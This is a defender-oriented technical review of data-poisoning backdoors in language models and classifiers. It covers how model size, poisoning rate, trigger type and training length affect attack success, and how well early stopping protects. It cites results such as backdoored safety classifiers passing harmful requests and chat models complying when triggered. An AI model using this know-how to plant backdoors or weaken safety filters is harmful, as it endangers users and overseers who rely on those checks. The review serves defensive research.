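Larger models usually learn a task from fewer examples. That could make them learn a backdoor from fewer examples too, or it could help them keep to what they have already learned about language. Wan and colleagues found some evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor and some that they are harder to backdoor.

Larger models were more vulnerable when the attack was tested on sentiment and abuse classification, using 100 wrong-label examples and models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The three-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts containing the trigger phrase as the smallest model. The rate levelled off between 3 and 11 billion parameters, but it was already near 100% and had little room to rise. Correct-label poisoning showed a similar gap. It succeeded 24.8% of the time on the smallest model, compared with 55.6% in the main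 experiment.

In another experiment, the trigger phrase was meant to spoil the model's output on any task, including summarising and answering questions. When the phrase was present, the smallest model's average score fell by 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's fell by 25.0. Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they transfer poisoned information better between tasks. That would explain the classification result, but it would also imply a larger drop for the larger model in this experiment, and the drop was smaller.

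Later studies of generated output mostly found that larger models are easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found this on average, but Google's Gemma-2 models probably followed the opposite trend. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), the average success rate of three attacks on models that write chip-design code rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so that only size differed. Success rose with size in every configuration.

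Recent results on classification are less regular. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six models that label requests as safe or unsafe. The attack succeeded when a model labelled a harmful request safe. The table gives the result of the strongest backdoor for each model.

| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 100% |
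| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 100% |
| OLMo-3 | 7 billion | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 70% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 96% |

The models come from four families with different training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. Even among the three Llama models, the middle-sized one resisted the attack best. But a backdoor against refusals worked best in that same model, so it was not robust in general. The trend that Wan and colleagues saw in one family of models is therefore a poor predictor of how vulnerable any particular classifier is. A defender has no good reason to choose a larger model for protection, and none of these results shows that a smaller one would be reliably safe.

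### What a poisoning rate tells a defender

A low poisoning rate does not show that a dataset is safe. A rule that tolerated 0.1% would allow one poisoned example in a dataset of 1,000 and 10,000 in a dataset of ten million. Collecting more clean data lowers the rate but does not remove the poisoned examples, which remained effective in most of the experiments above.

The poisoning rate is more useful alongside the dataset's size, because together they give the number of poisoned examples. The number needed for an attack to work varies. Fifty poisoned examples were enough for Wallace and colleagues' sentiment classifier, while 100 documents were too few in pretraining and 400 number lists had no effect. The kind of model also matters. At a rate of 1% on film-review sentences, *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports complete success against BERT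 and RoBERTa, while an LSTM resisted the attack. Dai and colleagues' attack on an LSTM worked at the same rate, but with a different trigger and longer texts.

The lower the poisoning rate, the harder the poison is to find by reading. At the 0.07% rate of Wallace and colleagues' attack, a random sample of 1,000 examples would contain fewer than one poisoned example on average, and nearly half of such samples would contain none. At a rate of 5%, a sample of 100 would contain about five. Adding clean data can therefore hurt a defender who relies on spot checks, because it makes the poisoned examples harder to find without making them much less effective.

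Defenders seldom know the poisoning rate, but they may be able to find out how many examples each outside source contributed. An account that supplied 300 of ten million reviews controls only 0.003% of the data, but 300 is several times the number that was enough to backdoor a sentiment classifier.

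## Does a model learn the trigger before or after the task?

Stopping training early can protect a classifier only if the model learns its ordinary task before the trigger. If it learns the trigger first, stopping early leaves a poor classifier with a working backdoor. Researchers have reported both orders. Three studies of language models found that attack success rises later than accuracy. A study of image classifiers found that networks fit poisoned examples fastest, and a study of text classifiers found most poisoned examples among those the model predicted most confidently.

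### Attack success that lags behind accuracy

When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 with a film title as the trigger, validation accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while the attack success rate climbed gradually. This result covers one trigger phrase and poisoned examples that contain it, so it doesn't show how quickly a model learns from poisoned examples that never mention the trigger.

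Wan and colleagues saw the same lag in instruction-tuned models with 3 and 11 billion parameters. Most of the change in attack success came between the third and sixth of ten epochs, well after validation accuracy had risen. Larger models needed fewer epochs to reach the same success rate.

The loss on the poisoned examples suggests that the model was late to fit them, as well as late to apply the backdoor to new tasks. Wan and colleagues measured success on tasks that were absent from the training data, so the success rates alone can't rule out a backdoor that formed early and then took several epochs to spread. They also ranked about 5,000 training examples, 100 of them poisoned, from highest to lowest loss. Before any fine-tuning, half of the poisoned examples were in the top 22.4% of the ranking. After two epochs, half were in the top 6.3%, so the model had made more progress on the clean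 examples than on the poisoned ones. After six epochs, half were in the top 53.2%, roughly where they would be if scattered at random.

False labels plausibly explain the delay. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reviews are hostile reviews labelled "positive", and that the model starts by giving every label a probability of 50%. At first, the poisoned reviews contribute 1% of the total loss, so the clean ones largely determine what the model learns. Once the model has learned the task, the loss is about 0.05 on a clean review and 3.0 on a poisoned one, as in the earlier James Bond example. The 100 poisoned reviews now contribute about 37% of the total. Correct-label poisoning doesn't cause this shift, because learning the task lowers the loss on the poisoned examples too.

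### The two-stage account

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) proposed a general account of this lag in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. The model mainly learns the task in a first stage, which they call moderate fitting, and learns the trigger as well in a second stage, overfitting.

Their learning curves come from RoBERTa on SST-2 with rare words as triggers. They left RoBERTa's own parameters fixed and trained small add-ons of different sizes. With a relatively large one, accuracy rose first, attack success followed, and both ended high. With a very small one, accuracy fluctuated before ending high, and attack success stayed low.

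They also plotted the model's internal representations of positive sentences, negative sentences, and the same negative sentences with a trigger word inserted. Early in training, the positive and negative sentences had already separated, but the sentences with triggers lay almost on top of the ordinary negative ones, so the trigger made little difference to the model at that point. Later, the sentences with triggers formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word. With the very small add-on, the plot from late in training still looked like the early one.

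To test whether the lag is specific to backdoors, Zhu and colleagues built an unpoisoned training set. They mixed the 6,920 full sentences of SST-2 with 464 items from AG News, a collection of news stories sorted into four topics, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on both tasks at once.

| Training | Film reviews (6,920 examples) | News topics (464 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 94.95% | 92.79% |
| 1 epoch | 93.68% | 83.92% |
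| Learning rate 0.000005 | 94.23% | 93.05% |
| Learning rate 0.0000005 | 91.93% | 69.13% |

Less training reduced accuracy much more on the rarer task than on the common one, so a minority pattern can lag without any false labels or triggers. However, the model had already learned most of the rarer task after one epoch, when its accuracy was 84%, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four topics. These figures fit two overlapping processes, with one running behind the other, better than the "strict order of two stages" that Zhu and colleagues describe.

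Their own experiments also include an exception: with sentence structure as the trigger on AG News, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate reduced attack success by much. They suggest that the paraphrasing that creates this trigger changes news items so heavily that the trigger becomes easy to learn.

### Evidence from mislabelled data

The two-stage account builds on research into random labelling errors. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text after randomly changing up to half of the labels. Training went through three phases:

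- **Fitting:** performance on the training and validation sets rose quickly.
- **Settling:** both stayed flat for several epochs. The model gave mislabelled words their correct labels, so it scored worse than random guessing against the false ones.
- **Memorisation:** the model learned the false labels one by one, and validation performance fell.

With 30% of the labels wrong, validation performance in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with correct labels. The model learned most examples in the first epochs and almost no new ones in the third and fourth. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related model, went through the same phases.

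Two later studies of arithmetic have conflicting results on whether this order is general. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models were trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models almost always gave the correct answers to the wrongly labelled sums, although the training set never contained those answers. They memorised the wrong answers only afterwards. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models memorised wrong answers faster than right ones, and the gap was larger when wrong answers were rarer. This result held for three training algorithms.

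Random errors are also an imperfect stand-in for a backdoor because they share no pattern. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared simulated errors with real annotation errors in the same kind of name-finding task. Models started memorising the real errors immediately but took much longer to start memorising the simulated ones, probably because real errors follow patterns that a model can learn. A trigger that always appears with the same label is a very regular pattern, so the long settling phase is weak evidence that a model would ignore a trigger for several epochs.

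Another experiment by Tänzer and colleagues resembles backdoor poisoning more closely because it concerns a rare but consistent pattern. They removed most of the sentences that contained one type of name and varied how many remained. BERT needed about 25 sentences before it could recognise that type in new text, and its performance levelled off at about 100. In a biomedical dataset, the minimum was nearly 50. With fewer sentences, BERT fitted them in earlier epochs but generalised worse. A model can therefore fit a handful of planted examples early without learning a trigger that works on new inputs.

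### Image classifiers that fit the poison first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues found the opposite order in images. They used each of nine attacks to poison 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and trained a neural network on each poisoned version. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Of the three slower attacks, one was a correct-label attack and two targeted the network's internal features rather than visible patterns.

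Li and colleagues consider fast learning a basic weakness of backdoors. They argue that if a trigger is hard to learn, the attack will be weak or need more poisoned examples. This explains why models learn strong attacks faster than weak ones, but it doesn't establish that they learn the trigger before the task. A model can still learn the task first if it is even easier than the trigger, as sentiment classification may be for a model pretrained on billions of words.

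The averages also hide variation between examples. Some poisoned images kept a high loss, and the loss on clean images gradually fell to similar levels as the loss on most poisoned ones. After 20 epochs of ordinary training with a patch trigger, only 26% of the images in the lowest 1% by loss were poisoned. Random selection would give 10%.

Li and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Yanyao Shen and Sujay Sanghavi, which found that image networks are more accurate on clean examples early in training. They note that the study tested only simple patch triggers, but this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since a patch was among the triggers their own network learned quickly.

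More recent work shows that the timing depends on the trigger. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with six attacks and examined their internal representations at several stages. Images with a small patch formed a separate cluster early in training, as did images with a pattern blended across the whole picture. When the trigger was a slight warping of the image, the poisoned examples stayed mixed with the clean ones at first and separated later. In a correct-label attack, the poisoned examples were scattered among the clean clusters and gradually merged with the target class.

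### Poisoned texts with high confidence

He and colleagues provide the main evidence that text classifiers also fit poisoned examples easily. They fine-tuned BERT for three epochs on data with a 20% poisoning rate. In each epoch, they recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to each example's label in the dataset, and then calculated a score:

score = average over epochs of 1 / (1 − *p*)

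The score magnifies small differences between probabilities near 100%. It is 10 for a probability of 90%, 100 for 99% and 1,000 for 99.9%. With rare-word triggers on SST-2, most poisoned examples had high scores.

A high score doesn't show that the model learned an example early. Suppose the probabilities for a poisoned example over three epochs are 50%, 99% and 99.99%, and those for a clean example are 95%, 98% and 99%. The poisoned example scores about 3,400 and the clean one about 57, although the model was confident about the clean one first. The poisoned example's score comes almost entirely from the last epoch.

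Another comparison gives better evidence of early learning. He and colleagues also ranked examples by the plain average of *p*, which an uncertain first epoch would lower. Only a small fraction of the top 1% of the dataset, about 670 examples, were clean, so at least some poisoned examples must have had high probabilities from the first epoch onwards. This evidence covers only a small share of the roughly 13,500 poisoned examples.

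He and colleagues then tested whether training dynamics alone could identify the poisoned examples. They removed the same number of examples as their full filter had, retrained the classifier and measured attack success again. The task in QNLI, the second dataset, is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | After filtering | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
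| SST-2, inserted sentence | 100.0% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| QNLI, inserted sentence | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| SST-2, synonym choice | 97.7% | 95.6% | 22.4% |
| QNLI, synonym choice | 99.2% | 48.8% | 13.4% |

The method removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect when the trigger was an inserted sentence, but on SST-2 it barely weakened the synonym attack. He et al. suggest that the model may need longer training to link synonym patterns to the target label, which would make the poisoned examples harder to spot in the first three epochs.

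The filter could have removed half to three-quarters of the poisoned examples and still left the success rate at 95.6%. In the same study, the synonym attack succeeded 94.2% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5% and 96.5% at 10%. On QNLI, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time at a poisoning rate of only 1%, so the drop to 48.8% suggests that fewer than 1,000 of the 20,000 poisoned examples were left. If so, the model had fitted most of the synonym examples in that dataset with high confidence after all. These estimates are rough, because the examples that escape a filter are not a random sample.

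### Five studies on different clocks

The studies disagree less than their conclusions imply, because they used very different amounts of poison and measured different things.

| Study | Model and data | Poisoned examples per epoch | Measure | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | RoBERTa, film reviews | up to 50 | attack success on new text | task |
| Wan and colleagues | T5, ten text datasets | 100 | attack success on new tasks, and loss on poisoned examples | task |
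| Zhu and colleagues | RoBERTa, film reviews | about 690 at a 10% rate | attack success on new text | task, with exceptions |
| Li and colleagues | image network, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | loss on poisoned examples | trigger |
| He and colleagues | BERT, film reviews | about 13,500 | confidence on poisoned examples | trigger, for some examples |

In the image experiment, the network had trained on poisoned pictures 10,000 times by the end of the second epoch, when the loss on them was close to zero for most attacks. The model that Wan and colleagues trained with 100 poisoned examples had trained on them only 1,000 times after all ten epochs. A backdoor that forms in the first epoch of one experiment may therefore have needed more training on poisoned examples than one that forms in the sixth epoch of another. This would agree with Souly and colleagues' finding that an attack's success depends on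 how many poisoned examples the model has trained on so far.

Experiments support part of this explanation. Li and colleagues tested a patch trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher rates. Zhu and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and used the very small add-on. For sentence-structure triggers, attack success rose from 42.1% at a 10% poisoning rate to 65.9% at 20%. For rare words, it rose only from 10.2% at a 2.5% rate to 14.5% at 12.5%. Models therefore learn a trigger faster when more of the data is poisoned. Neither test showed the order reversing as the rate changed, so it is still an inference that poisoning rates account for the disagreement between the studies.

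The length of an epoch also differs, even between studies of the same dataset. Zhu and colleagues used the 6,920 full sentences of SST-2, while He and colleagues used 67,349 sentences and fragments, so one epoch in the second study contains almost as many examples as ten in the first. He and colleagues recorded one probability per example in each epoch, so they would have missed any brief stage early in the first epoch when the model had learned the task but not yet the trigger. Both results could therefore be right.

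The difference in measures matters too, but it can't fully explain the differing results. A model might fit poisoned examples early and apply the trigger to new inputs only later, as BERT did with rare types of name. But in Wan and colleagues' experiment, even the loss on the poisoned examples fell slowly. A direct test would track both that loss and attack success on new inputs throughout each training run, and vary the number of poisoned examples between runs.

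### Pretraining and learning rate

Zhu and colleagues proposed two other reasons for the conflict with the image results. Li and colleagues used a network with no pretraining, and they trained it with a high initial learning rate. A pretrained model already represents many features useful for the ordinary task, which could help it learn that task before the trigger.

They tested this idea with an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned it on poisoned CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.0005, one two-hundredth of the rate in the earlier study. With a patch trigger, accuracy was high and attack success low for the first few epochs. So image models can also learn the task before the trigger, as text models usually do. But the two experiments differed in pretraining, learning rate, architecture and what the researchers measured, so the comparison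 doesn't show which difference mattered.

But when the trigger was a pattern blended across the whole image, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate seemed to protect the same network. Pretraining and a low learning rate therefore don't guarantee that a model learns the task before the trigger.

For random labelling errors, Tänzer and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining. A BERT model without pretraining had no settling phase and fitted the false labels steadily from the start. However, an image network pretrained on ImageNet had no clear settling phase either. Pretraining seems to delay memorisation in these language models, but it may not do so in every network.

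Neither factor explains the disagreement among the text studies. Zhu et al. and He et al. both fine-tuned pretrained models, with rare words as triggers and a learning rate of 0.00002.

### How much the trigger changes the input

In several experiments that compared triggers under the same training conditions, the type of trigger clearly affected when the model learned it. At a poisoning rate of 10%, with the very small add-on, Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 11.6% for rare words and 42.1% for sentence structure. Part of that gap probably arises because even unpoisoned models misclassify paraphrased text more often. They attribute the rest to the fact that paraphrasing alters the whole sentence, while a rare word alters only one spot. The image results with the patch and the blended pattern fit this explanation.

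The extent of the change can't be the only factor in how early a model learns a trigger, though. The warping trigger that Liu and colleagues tested also affects the whole image, but so slightly that the network was slow to separate the poisoned examples. Synonym triggers may be a similar case in text, since they make small replacements across the sentence. Models seem most likely to learn a trigger early if it changes the input both widely and strongly, but these comparisons don't vary extent and strength separately.

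Defenders know whether their model is pretrained, and they set the learning rate, but the attacker chooses the trigger and, within limits, the number of poisoned examples. A defender therefore can't tell in advance whether the model will learn the trigger before or after the task in a particular training run.

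## Does stopping training early limit the attack?

Stopping training early weakens many backdoors, but by very different amounts. In published experiments, it cut the attack success rate by as much as 71 percentage points with one trigger and hardly at all with another. It also made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary text. Defenders can't measure attack success, so they can't tell whether they have stopped early enough.

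### Stopping at the validation peak

Stopping training when validation accuracy peaks, as is usual, did not protect the classifiers that Wallace and colleagues attacked. They stopped this way in all their poisoning experiments, including those where the attack succeeded every time with 50 poisoned examples that contained the trigger phrase.

Peak validation accuracy is a poor place to stop because accuracy stays almost level for much of training while attack success keeps climbing. The peak is just where the model happened to classify a few more sentences correctly, and it can easily come after the backdoor has formed.

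Poisoned examples in the validation set could push the peak in validation accuracy later still, since a backdoored model predicts their false labels. If five of 1,000 validation examples are poisoned, measured accuracy rises by up to half a percentage point as the backdoor forms. When the accuracy curve is nearly flat, that could lead the developer to choose a backdoored version over an earlier, cleaner one.

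Wallace and colleagues found that stopping before the peak gives a "moderate defense" but somewhat reduces accuracy. They note that the defender doesn't need to know anything about the attack. Early stopping also shortens training, whereas filtering the data or inspecting the finished model adds work. But their evidence is the learning curve for a single trigger phrase, the film title, using poisoned examples that contain it. They don't show a curve for poisoned examples that omit the phrase, which were the paper's main subject.

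### From ten epochs to two

Wan and colleagues measured how stopping training early affects both the attack and the model's accuracy. They used wrong-label poisoning with the trigger phrase "James Bond" on their instruction-tuned model with three billion parameters. After the usual ten epochs, the attack success rate, which is the share of hostile texts mentioning James Bond that the model lets through, was 92.8%. After two epochs it was 21.4%, but validation accuracy was 4.5 points lower.

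Some of those 214 errors were probably not caused by the backdoor. A model trained for only two epochs makes more ordinary mistakes than one trained for longer, including on texts with the trigger. The backdoor's effect after two epochs may therefore be smaller than 21.4%. To separate the two kinds of error, researchers would need to compare the model with an unpoisoned one that had also trained for two epochs.

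Other features of the experiment make early stopping look more effective than a defender should expect. Attack success rose mostly between the third and sixth epochs, so stopping after two epochs happened to come just before the rise. A defender who had halved training from ten epochs to five could still have ended up with much of the backdoor in place. Larger models reached the same attack success in fewer epochs, which would leave less time to stop safely.

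The poisoned examples also had false labels, which probably make the model learn the trigger later. Wan and colleagues did not report testing early stopping against poisoned examples with correct labels, and their result is weak evidence that it would work against them.

### Results for other triggers

Zhu and colleagues tested shorter training on more triggers and datasets than anyone else in this literature. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten, two or one epochs on SST-2, AG News and HSOL (posts labelled for hate speech and offensive language), using either rare words or sentence structure as the trigger. In most of the six combinations of trigger and dataset, fewer epochs greatly reduced attack success and had little effect on accuracy. The exception was the sentence-structure trigger on AG News, where attack success stayed high even after one epoch.

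They then tried two more triggers on SST-2, an inserted sentence and text rewritten in the style of the Bible.

| Epochs | Inserted sentence: clean accuracy | Inserted sentence: attack success | Bible style: clean accuracy | Bible style: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 94.62% | 100.00% | 94.29% | 87.28% |
| 10 | 94.89% | 99.89% | 94.23% | 86.18% |
| 2 | 93.03% | 86.95% | 94.01% | 72.15% |
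| 1 | 90.77% | 35.20% | 93.79% | 61.84% |

With the inserted sentence as the trigger, stopping after two epochs instead of ten lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and the attack still worked 87% of the time. Stopping after one epoch reduced the attack's success rate to 35% but lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. The backdoor formed largely during the second epoch, when the model was still gaining more than two points of accuracy on its ordinary task. No stopping point in the table gives both a good classifier and a weak backdoor.

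With the Bible style, stopping after one epoch limited the attack less, lowering its success rate by 24 points to 62%. Accuracy fell by only 0.44 points, or eight of SST-2's 1,821 test sentences, which could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues report no error bars, so the small differences in this table deserve little weight.

The remaining 62% isn't all due to the backdoor, because unpoisoned models also misclassify restyled text. Their error rate on these sentences must be lower than the 79.5% that Shen and colleagues measured for poetry, since the model's attack success after one epoch was already below that. Without a figure for an unpoisoned RoBERTa on the same sentences, we can't tell how much of the backdoor was left.

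The two triggers are also hard to compare because Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high for the Bible style as for the inserted sentence. One epoch at the higher rate changes the model much more, as shown by its accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 90.8% at the lower rate. Some of the difference in attack success may therefore come from the learning rate instead of the trigger. At the higher rate, the inserted sentence might also have worked after one epoch.

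Zhu and colleagues themselves conclude that fewer epochs are sometimes not enough to keep a model from learning the trigger.

### Attacks that work after one to three epochs

He and colleagues did not test early stopping, but they fine-tuned BERT for only three epochs, and their results for undefended models show how strong a backdoor can become in that time. The table gives these results for synonym triggers at different poisoning rates.

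| Poisoning rate | SST-2 (67,349 examples) | QNLI (100,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.9% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Unpoisoned model | 22.4% | 13.4% |

Three epochs of training were enough for models to learn a backdoor with synonym triggers. With 1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor added about 62 points to the unpoisoned rate on SST-2 and about 82 on QNLI. This happened even though He and colleagues suspect that models need longer training to learn synonym triggers, which could make early stopping more effective against them.

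Both datasets are large, so three epochs is a lot of training. OLID, a collection of posts labelled for offensive language, has only 11,916 training examples. When He and colleagues poisoned 20% of them, the attack succeeded 94.4% to 100% of the time after three epochs, depending on the trigger. Unpoisoned models already made the same errors in 33% to 57% of cases, so the backdoors added between 43 and 67 percentage points. Stopping after three epochs therefore gave no real protection on the smaller dataset either, although 20% is a high poisoning rate.

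Some backdoors form within a single epoch, as Souly and colleagues found with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. One of their Llama models trained once on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, in batches of 32, which is about 31 parameter updates. It then complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and still refused those without it.

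These were chat models, and their backdoors changed what they wrote. That might be quicker to learn than a new link between a phrase and a label, since the models could already write German and comply with requests. The Llama model's learning rate was also ten times the one Zhu and colleagues used for the inserted sentence. The results show that limiting training to one epoch doesn't guarantee that a model won't learn a backdoor, even on a dataset of 1,000 examples, but they don't show that a classifier would learn a trigger in 31 updates.

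### Why the number of epochs is a poor guide

The length of an epoch depends on the size of the training set, so the table compares how many examples the models had processed by the end of training, counting repeats.

| Experiment | Examples per epoch | Epochs | Examples processed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 96% |
| Zhu and colleagues, inserted sentence | 6,920 | 1 | 6,920 | 35.2% |
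| Wan and colleagues, "James Bond" | about 5,000 | 2 | about 10,000 | 21.4% |
| He and colleagues, synonyms, 1% poisoned | 67,349 | 3 | about 202,000 | 83.9% |

He and colleagues trained on SST-2 with its sentence fragments, and Zhu and colleagues trained on it without them, so three epochs in the first experiment contain 29 times as many examples as one epoch in the second. A developer using the larger version who cut training from three epochs to one would still process nearly as many examples as Zhu and colleagues did in the ten-epoch run they treated as undefended. To match their one-epoch run, the developer would have to stop about a tenth of the way through the first epoch. Fragments are shorter than sentences, so the difference in the amount of text is smaller than the difference in the number of examples, but still large.

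Counting examples doesn't solve the problem, because the Llama model processed the fewest examples in the table but has the highest attack success rate. One in ten of its examples was poisoned, and its learning rate was high. The attack mostly failed on the "James Bond" model, which had trained on each of its 100 poisoned examples twice, but succeeded on GPT-3.5-Turbo with fewer than 100 poisoned examples.

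Batch size matters too, because it determines how many updates a model gets in each epoch. Souly and colleagues updated GPT-3.5-Turbo after every example, so one pass through 1,000 examples gave 1,000 updates, compared with about 31 for Llama. In their pretraining experiments, models needed more poisoned examples when those examples were packed into fewer batches. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. If so, two developers who train for one epoch on the same data could get different results because one uses smaller batches.

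A rule such as "never train for more than two epochs" therefore doesn't give the same protection in every case. Stopping after two epochs worked for Wan and colleagues, but in the experiment with the inserted sentence the attack still succeeded 87% of the time at that point.

### Nothing shows the defender when to stop

Researchers choose a good stopping point by looking at the attack success curve, which a defender does not have. Wallace and colleagues list the lack of a good stopping criterion as a drawback of early stopping. Wan and colleagues agree and say that the victim must make a "judgment call" about how much accuracy to give up.

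The defender can see validation accuracy and training loss, but cannot tell from either when the backdoor forms. If 50 of the 67,349 examples in SST-2 have wrong labels, and each has a loss of 3.0 before the model learns the trigger and almost zero afterwards, learning the backdoor lowers the average loss over the whole dataset by about 0.002. This is less than the loss normally varies from batch to batch.

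A developer could limit the accuracy loss by training for the usual time, saving a copy of the model at regular intervals, and then using the earliest copy whose validation accuracy is within, say, two points of the best. The figures from Zhu and colleagues give a rough idea of the results. For the inserted sentence, the developer would use the model from the second epoch, and the attack would still succeed 87% of the time. For the Bible style, the developer would use the model from the first epoch or earlier, and the attack would succeed 62% of the time or perhaps less. With a limit of five points, the developer could use the one-epoch model in both cases, and attack success would be 35% for the inserted sentence and at most about 62% for the Bible style.

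Such a rule limits how much performance the classifier loses, but it does not determine how much early stopping weakens the attack. With the same two-point limit, early stopping reduces the attack's success rate by 13 points for one trigger and 24 for another, and the developer does not find out which reduction they got.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs can't show a defender when to stop training against a backdoor, because the backdoor leaves that accuracy intact. This problem doesn't arise with attacks that lower accuracy. *Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective* (Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies one such attack, in which someone makes imperceptible changes to an entire image dataset so that models trained on it perform badly. People have proposed this as a way to protect private data from unwanted use. Early stopping works well against it. One leading method was seven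 times less effective when training stopped at epoch 8. Anyone with some clean test images can watch accuracy rise and then fall during training, and keep the most accurate version of the model.

### When is the loss of accuracy worth it?

Early stopping makes a classifier slightly less accurate overall, but if the training data was poisoned, it makes the classifier much more accurate on the few inputs that contain the trigger. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is and how often the trigger appears. If we assume that every error does the same harm, we can roughly calculate the trade-off from Wan and colleagues' results.

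Two epochs instead of ten add 4.5 errors per 100 inputs. If someone has poisoned the data, they also prevent 71.4 errors per 100 triggered inputs, meaning those that contain the trigger and whose true label is not the target. The two sides balance when

chance of attack × share of triggered inputs × 71.4 = 4.5

chance of attack × share of triggered inputs ≈ 6.3%

If the developer is certain that the data is poisoned, early stopping is worthwhile only when more than 6.3% of all inputs contain the trigger. If the chance of an attack is 10%, the share must be above 63%. If the chance is below 6.3%, early stopping can't be worthwhile, because the share would have to be more than 100%.

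For a general review classifier, early stopping causes far more mistakes than it prevents. If one review in 1,000 is a negative review of the targeted film, then in 100,000 reviews early stopping causes about 4,500 extra mistakes and, if there was an attack, prevents about 71 caused by the backdoor. Early stopping would be worthwhile only if each backdoor mistake did at least 63 times as much harm as an ordinary one, or 6,300 times as much if the chance of an attack were 1%.

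The break-even point is different if the classifier handles only texts about the trigger. If a studio uses it to sort reviews of this one film, and 40% of them are negative, early stopping breaks even when the chance of an attack is about 16%. That might be a reasonable estimate for data from a source the studio has reason to distrust.

The same calculation for the inserted sentence in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues gives a break-even value of 6.4% for one epoch, almost identical to the "James Bond" result. For two epochs it is 14.4%, so the milder version of the defence has the worse trade-off. The Bible style gives 1.8% for one epoch, but that figure depends on a difference of eight correctly classified sentences.

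The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that all errors do equal harm. In a survey of opinion, ordinary mistakes affect both positive and negative reviews and partly cancel out, while a backdoor's mistakes all shift the result in the same direction. The problem is more serious for an abuse filter. If the trigger is a rare word, almost no messages contain it until the attacker begins to use it. The attacker then decides how many messages contain the word and what else is in them, and a few threats that get through may do more harm than thousands of harmless posts wrongly blocked. A loss of 4.5 points could therefore be reasonable for an abuse filter, but probably not for a film-review classifier.

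The calculation also compares early stopping only with doing nothing. If another defence removes most of the backdoor with a smaller loss of accuracy, early stopping is a poor choice even where its benefit makes up for the accuracy it loses.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a test of early stopping on a backdoored text classifier in 2025 or 2026. Two studies of text-generating models varied the number of epochs, but their results differ.

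*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) used very little poison to train models that write short descriptions of computer code, with training lasting up to ten epochs. At poisoning rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, attack success was clearly lower in the first three epochs than in later ones. For two of the models, CodeT5 and PLBART, attack success at the lower rate averaged below 0.01% over the first three epochs and then rose sharply. This near absence of the backdoor in the early epochs is the clearest support for early stopping in any recent work.

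A third model, CodeT5+, behaved differently. With one type of trigger at the 0.05% rate, attack success was over 90% at epoch 4 and then fell steadily to about 25% by epoch 10. The study's explanation is that with too much training the model memorises the poisoned examples whole and no longer recognises the trigger in code it hasn't seen before. A defender who stopped training at epoch 4 instead of epoch 10 would have been left with a far stronger backdoor, so stopping a little early could be worse than not stopping early at all.

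*Thought-Transfer* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Attack success rose sharply and levelled off around the third or fourth epoch, and scores on ordinary benchmarks followed a similar course. Stopping early enough to limit the attack would therefore also have lost much of the improvement in those scores. The study suggests that the poisoned examples contain useful reasoning, so the model learns from them at the same time as it learns from the clean ones. This fits the view that false labels cause much of the delay in classifiers' learning of a backdoor.

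### Attackers who expect early stopping

All these experiments tested early stopping on attacks not designed to survive it. An attacker who expects the defence could try to make the model learn the trigger sooner. There seems to be no published test of this on text classifiers, so early stopping may work less well against such an attacker than it did in these experiments.

Existing results suggest that an attacker could adapt to early stopping to some extent. In experiments by He and colleagues, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased attack success on SST-2 from 83.9% to 94.2%, with training held at three epochs. More poisoned examples can therefore partly make up for limited training. The type of trigger also matters, since a trigger based on sentence structure still worked on AG News after a single epoch.

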